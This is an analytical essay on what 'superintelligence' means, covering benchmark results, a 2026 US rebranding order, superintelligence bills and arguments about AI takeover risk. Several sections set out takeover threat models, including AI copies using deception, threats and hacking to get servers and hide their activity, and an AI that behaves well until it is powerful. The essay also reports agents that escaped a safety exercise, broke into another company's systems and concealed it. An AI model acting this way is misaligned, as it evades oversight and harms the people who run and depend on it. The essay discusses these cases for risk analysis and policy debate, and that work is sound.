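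The result also depends on how we count tasks. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes counting jobs instead. In his "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan describe, an AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would call AI "transformative" once it could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. A model could beat most people at most tasks and still fail this test, because an employee also has to do the parts of the job that the model is bad at.

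If a definition includes physical tasks, current AI may not meet it. Most adults can cook a meal or make a bed, but a language model can do neither unless it can control a robot.

Tests of robot control are hard to interpret because the result depends on how much of the work other software does. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let models control bodies ranging from a simulated humanoid to a real four-legged robot, and varied how detailed the models' commands had to be. If a model only has to tell a robot to walk to a table while other software keeps the robot upright, success shows that the model can plan. If the model commands the motors itself, success also shows that it can keep the robot balanced.

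Definitions that cover only cognitive tasks can leave out much of this. But Aguirre's definition requires a machine to far surpass people in *all* domains, which would include physical work such as plumbing.

### Failures on easy questions

AI's mistakes on simple tasks are a more serious problem for anyone who thinks superintelligence has arrived. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as ones about identifying colours. They built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. They then repeated each question, asked close variants of it, and gave credit only if the model was right every time. The five models averaged 86% by this standard.

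The gap between the two scores shows what kind of mistakes these are. Take 97% as the single-try score, and assume that the variants are as hard as the originals. If a model always failed on the same 3% of questions, its score would still be 97% when it had to be right every time. Instead, the models slipped at least once on 14% of the questions. On those, they must still have been right about

(97 − 86) / 14 ≈ 79%

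of the time. The models can usually answer the questions they get wrong, so they lack consistency more than ability.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped far less with these errors than with mistakes about text, which suggests that the models often misread the picture before they start to reason. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

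These figures probably exaggerate how often AI fails at simple things, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a model had already answered incorrectly. People also make mistakes when they answer dozens of easy questions in a row, so even careful adults might score 95% rather than 100%, which would make 86% look less bad.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) found weaker visual ability in AI. People have solved all 2,876 of its questions. A model gets credit for a question if it is right at least once in three tries. The best of eight models scored 65.6%, so it failed all three times on almost 1,000 questions. The score doesn't show why a model failed, and it isn't comparable with the one from Humanity's First Exam, which tested other models and included questions without pictures.

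### Better than the best person at nearly all tasks

AI doesn't meet this standard if it has to beat the best specialist in each field. In forecasting, it has matched strong human forecasters on some tests but hasn't clearly beaten teams of them. In research, reviewers have rejected papers that AI agents wrote. R&D World reports that agents given six days and $3,000 each did the reading, coding and experiments competently but kept pursuing weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' comments.

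The visual mistakes matter here too, because many jobs depend on sight. Surgeons, electricians and biologists at microscopes all have to judge what they see, so this one weakness keeps AI below the best people in many fields. If developers fix it, AI could catch up in all those fields at once, and the verdict could change.

Outsiders have tested unreleased models much less than released ones, which is another reason for doubt. But to count as superintelligence, the unreleased models would have to be better than the best people at almost everything, including judging which research is worth doing, and nobody has published evidence that they are.

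Today's models would count as superintelligent if they only had to beat each person individually across all fields combined. No individual can match them at mathematics, programming, law, medicine and a hundred languages together. Even a brilliant mathematician would lose to them on most mental tasks outside mathematics.

### Better than a large group of experts at nearly all tasks

AI is far from meeting this standard, which is roughly the one DeepMind proposes. Large groups of experts can check each other's work and cover each other's gaps. They can also run a hospital or build a particle accelerator, and no AI system has shown that it could do either unaided.

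Mathematics comes closest to being an exception, because AI has solved problems the whole field was stuck on, but even this doesn't show that AI would win DeepMind's contest. No conjecture has ever had 20,000 mathematicians working on it together for ten years, and we don't know how many of AI's results such a group would have found.

Nobody can run the contest, so this verdict rests on judgment. It is still more likely to be right than the verdict on individual experts, because a system that loses to the best individuals in many fields will also lose to organised groups of them.

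### Who says that superintelligence has arrived

The most prominent person to say so is US President Donald Trump. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that on 4 December 2026 Trump said AI "is indeed super" and that "super" was a much more accurate word than "artificial". He did not claim that AI beats the best people at nearly everything. Under his administration's definition, all AI is Super Intelligence, however capable it is.

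Others make similar claims about AGI. According to Fletcher and Khan, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some models have already reached a kind of AGI, and pointed out that Claude writes code about as well as the company's best engineers. Elon Musk claims in a lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4, released in 2023, was already a form of AGI. Amodei and Musk both have a stake in whether current models count as AGI, since her company sells Claude and his lawsuit is partly about what OpenAI may do with its technology.

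Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* presents a more thoughtful version of the claim. A friend of its writer, Deni Ellis Béchard, thinks people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, and perhaps superhuman. Béchard cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argues that people move the border of "real intelligence" whenever a machine crosses it. For example, chess seemed to require thought until a computer won at it.

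This complaint is fair to make about people who raise the standard after each success, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom's definition, which has required superiority in virtually all domains since 2014, or to DeepMind's, which compares AI with experts who have only the technology of 2010. The visitors from 1995 might also change their minds after watching the same model misread a simple picture.

People who say that superintelligence is still to come use much more demanding definitions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that it is coming soon, and described a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, told Newsweek that superintelligence surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, and called it the next stage of AI's evolution. Sam Altman's June 2025 essay declared that the takeoff was under way, but said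 only that humanity was close to building superintelligence.

In these statements, therefore, Trump and Wang don't disagree about what AI can do. By Zidkia's definition, which is close to the usual one, Wang is right that superintelligence hasn't arrived.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

Trump had disliked the word "artificial" for some time. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the campaign to July 2025, when Trump asked for a new name because, he said, AI was "pure genius". In December he tried out "supreme intelligence". In September 2026 he asked his followers on social media to choose a name, and on 22 September he told the United Nations that American documents would use "Super Intelligence" from then on.

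The phrase Trump picked was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'*. Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that it was unclear whether Trump meant the established idea, and that the White House did not immediately answer when asked. In the same speech, he dismissed warnings that AI could kill everyone. Many of the people who give those warnings use "superintelligence" for the kind of AI they fear.

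A week later Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the copy Trump posted also carried the signatures of six technology leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

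The order changes no existing law. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, by the law firm Wiley, gives the order's number as 14434 and explains that statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording. The order takes its definition of Super Intelligence from the statute that defines AI, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. Spam filters and film recommendation programs cannot hold a conversation, but they meet this definition and so now officially count as Super Intelligence.

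The borrowed definition was meant to be temporary. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that Kratsios's proposal also had to cover possible changes to existing laws' references to AI and any further executive action. The 60 days ended on 28 November, and Kratsios doesn't appear to have published a definition. On 6 December, Giella still gave the borrowed definition and mentioned no replacement. Kratsios may have submitted a draft privately, but even a published proposal would have no legal force until Congress passed it.

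Congress may not want to call AI "SI". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a model that had reached or come close to "the high bar of super intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Even Trump's own party has been slow to adopt the new term. Only one in 12 of Republican politicians' online posts about AI since Trump's order had used it, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in *Trump's Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag* (Kimmins, 2026).

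Agencies mostly comply but often mix the two names. Giella found that the Department of Energy had announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", while half of the 12 projects on its list had "AI" in their descriptions. Dickey expects organisations that deal with the government to have trouble managing two vocabularies that only sometimes refer to the same systems.

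The renaming is therefore not evidence that AI has become superintelligent, but it makes the word harder to use in law. A politician who proposes to ban superintelligence now has to explain that the ban would not cover everything the government calls superintelligence.

### Definitions in bills and campaigns

A vague definition does little harm in an essay but more in a law, where somebody has to decide whether a particular system meets it and a company that guesses wrong may face prosecution.

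Two bills in the US Congress define artificial superintelligence, though neither is law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, unveiled the second bill in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the bill's main terms.

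The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on superintelligence, which its preamble describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes this demand and names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the statement's supporters.

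| Text | Operative words | What would follow | What a regulator would have to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal, "artificial superintelligence" | AI that can "match or exceed" people "across most domains or tasks", work alone for long periods, and perhaps escape control by changing itself | Reports and policy options for Congress | Performance against people on an agreed list of tasks, length of unsupervised work, and ability to evade control |
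| Hawley–Blumenthal, "advanced" AI | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers must give the government information and take part in testing before release | Number and speed of chips, and how long they ran |
| Sanders–Casar | AI that can "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could disempower humanity | A ban, with up to 20 years in prison | Performance against people on a "broad range" of tasks, and ability to seize power |
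| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No development before "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in" | A prohibition, if governments adopted it | Superiority over all humans, agreement among scientists, and public opinion |

The bills set a much lower bar than the statement does, because a system need only "match" people, and only in most domains rather than virtually all. Such a system would usually be called human-level AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the second bill as a ban on AI that exceeds human cognition, but the sponsors' summary also covers AI that equals it.

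Read literally, the Sanders–Casar definition could already apply to AI that people use every day, because current models match a typical adult on a broad range of mental tasks. They may not qualify if "human" means the best experts, but the summary doesn't specify which is meant. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a court would still have to interpret the definition, and a developer who faced 20 years in prison would want to know beforehand whether it covered their system. The bill's second test, the ability to disempower humanity, is closer to the sponsors' concerns, but no regulator could test it directly without running the experiment that the law is supposed to prevent.

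The bill therefore also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify its own functions. Laboratories can test for each of these, but some systems may already show them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety exercise, broke into another company's systems to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they had done. If that counts as deceiving people, the ban would cover AI that falls well short of superintelligence by any scholarly definition.

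Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of superintelligence avoids this problem because it doesn't trigger any duty for companies. The Department of Energy, which calls all its own AI "Super Intelligence", would use the definition to watch for artificial superintelligence and advise Congress. That advice could include proposals for nationalisation.

Companies' duties under their bill depend on computing power instead, which is far easier to check. If 30,000 chips each average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they reach the threshold after

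10²⁶ / (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds,

or about 96 days. An inspector could compare that with the company's purchases and electricity bills. A developer that ignored its duties would have to pay at least $1 million a day.

This threshold is weak because computing power doesn't measure ability. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 could be matched two years later with about 10²⁵, and the rule wouldn't cover the newer model. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution that became law.

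A ban on *developing* superintelligence, like those in the Sanders–Casar bill and the institute's statement, would also require regulators to predict what a model can do before it is trained, since they can test it only afterwards. Computing power is a flawed measure, but it is one of the few things they can count in advance. The statement's other conditions are no easier to apply. A government could poll scientists and the public, but it would have to decide which scientists to ask and whether 60% or 90% of them made a "broad consensus".

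Companies have less reason to be precise. Meta promises "personal superintelligence" that helps people reach their own goals, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's system a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" may be limited to one field, such as medicine, so it might have to meet only the lowest of the four bars.

Companies try to define AGI precisely when money depends on the definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on when OpenAI reached it. According to Fletcher and Khan, leaked documents showed that the two companies had tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. An accountant can check a profit figure, but a company could earn that much from a product that nobody would call intelligent. In October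 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement of AGI. The experts still have to choose which humans to compare the system with, which tasks to include, and by how much the system must outperform them.

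## Whether arguments about danger need superintelligence

If the critics are right that no machine will ever be much more intelligent than people, fear of an AI takeover might seem pointless. Benthall (2015) drew a similar conclusion in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, where he wrote that people should worry less about an intelligence explosion and more about access to data. His argument, which he didn't call decisive, was that an AI can't become much better at prediction just by rewriting its own program. It can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and it can't run them faster than its chips allow. To improve further, it needs more hardware or better data from outside.

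But an AI might be able to get more hardware by earning money or breaking into other people's computers. It could then become dangerous without becoming any cleverer.

### Karnofsky's population of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He asks whether AI systems would win if they turned against people together, not why they would do so. He assumes that each system can do roughly any intellectual work that a person can do from a computer, and no more.

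His figures come from a report by Ajeya Cotra, adjusted for a world in which such AI arrives around 2036. Training the system takes 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run the system for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and look for ways to run more copies on each chip.

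The result depends on how much more computing power it takes to train the system than to run it. If training took only 10²⁶ operations and running a copy still took 10¹⁴ a second, the same calculation would give about 32,000 copies, roughly the staff of a large company. The owner might have far more chips than one training run uses, so this isn't an upper limit. But it shows that Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions is an illustration rather than a forecast.

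Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop dangerous AI systems, because they could prepare by using payment, deception or threats to get people to rent other servers for them. They could also exploit security holes to make a company's computers appear to be doing its work while doing something else. He expects some warning signs, but notes that rebels often wait until they have a real chance of winning. Keeping human-level AI on a few machines might not help either, because one escaped copy could spread to all the computers left free.

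Any of these steps could fail, and the argument assumes that systems with different owners would cooperate. It still shows that a limit on intelligence wouldn't make AI safe. A high price for running each copy would do more to weaken the argument, because the danger comes from numbers. (If the whole population outperformed humanity, some definitions would count it as a collective superintelligence, but no single copy would have to be smarter than a person.)

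### Carlsmith's condition

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets a different requirement. His argument has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI that has advanced capabilities, makes plans, and understands what it could do with more power.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use it.
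3. It will be much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

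Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5%, and raised it to over 10% in 2022.

He defines "advanced capabilities" as outperforming the best people at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. He says this doesn't require human-level AI or superintelligence. A system could qualify through hacking and military strategy even if it wrote bad novels, so the condition can apply to AI with uneven abilities.

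The requirements about planning and power rule out many systems that are superhuman at one thing. AlphaGo plans its moves, but it has no model of anything beyond the Go board, so it can't work out that more computers would help it win. A planner that understood this would usually have a reason to seek more computers, whatever its goal. But AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that an AI may have no use for more power if its goal is easy to satisfy or concerns only the near future.

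Carlsmith's argument needs some headroom, but only in tasks that bring power. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will never be much better than trained people at political forecasting and persuasion, it could still gain power through hacking or engineering. Carlsmith's condition is that AI can almost fully automate the tasks that bring power. Today's AI doesn't clearly meet it, since OpenAI's agents still fail at many research tasks.

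Carlsmith acknowledges that the low bar includes systems too weak to threaten humanity, which makes the argument depend more on the fifth premise. Limited headroom would make that premise less likely. But the total probability is the product of the premises' probabilities, so halving the fifth and changing nothing else only halves the total, say from 10% to 5%.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares need

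Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument relies much more heavily on AI becoming far more capable than humans. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *The Problem* presents the case made by MIRI, the institute they lead. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. The table shows how small headroom above human ability would affect each step of the argument.

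| Step in the argument | If headroom were small |
|---|---|
| AI won't stop at the human level | Fails for quality of thought, though AI could still be faster and more numerous |
| Very capable AI will pursue goals persistently | Survives, because any AI that finishes long and difficult tasks has to do this |
| Current training methods will give it the wrong goals | Partly survives, but people could check its work more easily and would have more chances to correct it |
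| It will want control over resources | Survives for many goals, though an AI that might lose has more reason to compromise |
| It will be able to destroy us | No longer follows, and needs a separate argument |

MIRI supports the last step by comparing AI to the chess program Stockfish. We can't predict Stockfish's moves, but we can predict that it will beat us. The comparison works because chess leaves so much room to play better than people do. There is no such room in tic-tac-toe, and nobody has shown that a war between people and AI would be more like chess.

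MIRI also describes a minimum that depends on speed instead of deeper thought. It imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that testing would keep them from developing technology ten thousand times faster, but expects them to need fewer tests and to work with tiny machines or microbes, which allow quick experiments. That is plausible for some weapons, but the critics dispute how far anyone can shorten the testing.

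The book also has a fallback argument. Its fictional takeover story, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), suggests that even an AI like a "moderately genius human" would outcompete us, because it could copy itself, think faster and never rest. This is close to Karnofsky's argument and supports his conclusion that AI *could* defeat humanity, but it doesn't support near-certainty that it would.

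If AI improved slowly and levelled off near human ability, people would also get more practice at controlling it, because each generation would be a fairly good rehearsal for the next. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares controlling superintelligence to landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere. A sudden leap in ability would remove the chance to rehearse, but Asterisk's *More Was Possible* criticizes the book for giving such a leap a major role in its story with little justification.

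### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object to the standard argument that superintelligent AI could wipe us out. Their objection applies even if superintelligence is possible. They reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

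Müller and Cannon think the two premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it has to mean general intelligence, which is like ours but greater and includes the ability to reflect on goals. In the second, it has to mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. They imagine a much-improved AlphaGo. To be dangerous, it has to think about things outside the game and realise that it could bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a system that can realise this couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

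Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether winning matters most, but it would judge by its own standard, which is winning at Go. Changing its goal would usually lead to fewer wins, so it would keep its goal. It could also know that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments without caring about the commandments.

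The reply assumes that an intelligent mind can have a fixed final goal, and Häggström admits that this makes it slightly circular. The reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and that anyone who knows them will act on them. Even then we might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour human survival.

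Häggström has the stronger argument. People have general intelligence and can reflect on their goals, yet intelligent people have planned massacres. The ability to reflect therefore doesn't guarantee good goals, though it may make them more likely. Müller and Cannon also accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps even on a catastrophic scale, if people designed or used it badly. Their objection to arguments about superintelligence doesn't rule out that danger.

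### Power and how to limit it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the word "intelligence" obscures what matters, which is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have far more power than their prehistoric ancestors because of better technology, not better brains. An AI can likewise be very capable without being powerful, because people can give it only the permissions it needs, monitor what it does, and build in automatic cut-offs.

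Greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring control, and two of Carlsmith's examples support this. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled what happened to mice. A single person with no education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

Some abilities are ways of getting power. A good hacker can start with few permissions and end up with many. OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety exercise, which shows that a leading company's limits on its AI can fail, though not that AI could keep what it gained once people fought back.

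People may also hand over power willingly. Karnofsky expects companies to give AI systems control of robots, weapons and business decisions because doing so is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and that regulation can strengthen the incentive to control it. They may be right about AI that fails often and visibly, but an AI that behaved well until it had enough power to stop would give its owner no commercial reason to restrict it before then.

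How far AI can surpass people therefore still matters to their proposal. If AI can never be much better than skilled people at breaking into computers, defenders who use AI have a good chance of keeping it out. If it can be far better, people will design safeguards with holes that only the AI can find.

### How probable superintelligence has to be

If Roache is right that an unlikely outcome can be worth preparing for, the question is how unlikely it can be. Let p be the probability of superintelligence and q the chance that it causes a disaster if it arrives. A precaution that costs C removes a share r of the risk of losing L. It's worth its cost if

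p × q × r × L > C.

Suppose that q is 10% and that the disaster would kill all 8 billion people. If each life is worth $1 million, much less than US regulators usually assume, the loss would be $8,000 trillion. The table shows how probable superintelligence would have to be to justify each of three precautions, using invented costs and effects.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Probability needed if everyone would die | Probability needed if a tenth would die |
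|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | $100 billion | 1% | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| A long pause | $20 trillion | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| A permanent ban | $360 trillion | 90% | 50% | Never worth it |

The earlier worked example gave superintelligence a probability between 0.7% and 65%, depending on the chance of large headroom. If superintelligence would mean that everyone dies, someone who gives it a 22% chance should support testing and a pause but not a ban, while someone who gives it 0.7% should support none of them. At 65%, all three are worth more than they cost, but the pause is better than the ban, with an expected net benefit of $240 trillion compared with $108 trillion.

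These figures leave out the danger from weaker AI. Suppose the person at 0.7% also sees a 30% chance that AI of the kind Karnofsky describes will arrive instead, with a 1% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is

0.007 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0037,

the same as if superintelligence had a probability of 3.7%. If testing would reduce both risks by the same share, it's now worth paying for. This is the practical importance of Karnofsky's and Carlsmith's arguments. Someone can be almost certain that superintelligence is impossible and still have a reason to take precautions.

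### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The calculation gives unreasonable results if we also count the people who might live in the future. If human survival would allow another 10¹⁶ people to exist, and their lives count equally, a one in 25 million chance of superintelligence would justify the $20 trillion pause. By assuming an even larger future population, we could justify almost any sacrifice for almost any fear. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport traces concern about rogue AI partly to this kind of reasoning. He describes a movement that thought it could be worth spending a lot now to prevent an extremely rare catastrophe.

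The objection resembles a standard reply to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. The same argument would support believing in a rival god who punishes Christians. Similarly, a pause has a tiny chance of dooming humanity by depriving it of an AI it needed to stop a plague. Nobody can say which of two such remote chances is larger, so neither is a useful basis for a decision.

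A claim that something has a tiny chance of happening still needs evidence. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that planned to improve its tools so much that it could take over most industries. Even a very small chance of such gains might tempt an investor, but Hanson asked what it would take to convince anyone that the company had that chance.

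This is a good objection to relying on vast stakes alone, but most people who warn about AI don't claim the risk is tiny. Häggström says he isn't making an argument like Pascal's, and puts the risk over the next hundred years at around 10%. Dario Amodei, whose company builds AI, gave a 25% chance that things go "really really badly", according to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. These are personal judgments and may be far too high. But at such probabilities, the lives of people already alive are enough to justify considerable precautions, even without counting future generations.

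### Who has to prove what

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion. That is a reasonable standard for belief, but people sometimes have to act before they have proof. Homeowners, for example, buy fire insurance without evidence that their house will burn.

Some sceptics reply that nobody wrote rules for aeroplanes before learning to fly. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI is already in use, and that safety methods may take longer to develop than the AI that needs them. They compare waiting to buying a fire extinguisher after the house catches fire. The aeroplane comparison also assumes that people can survive early failures and learn from them. Investigators could study each crash and make the next plane safer, but an early AI failure might be too large for that.

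The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development would be safe, which shifts the burden of proof to those who want to build it. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence* objects that this requires proving a negative about a system that doesn't exist, which may be impossible. Drug companies face a similar demand, but they can test a drug on a few volunteers before selling it to millions. Nobody can test a superintelligence without building one, although researchers could test their methods on weaker systems.

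The fairest rule is to require more evidence for more burdensome precautions. Safety research is a small burden, and even Müller and Cannon think the stakes make the risk worth investigating. A prohibition that lasts until scientists are satisfied is a pause, unless they can't be satisfied, in which case it is a permanent ban. In the example above, a pause requires a 5% probability of superintelligence, while a permanent ban requires 50%.
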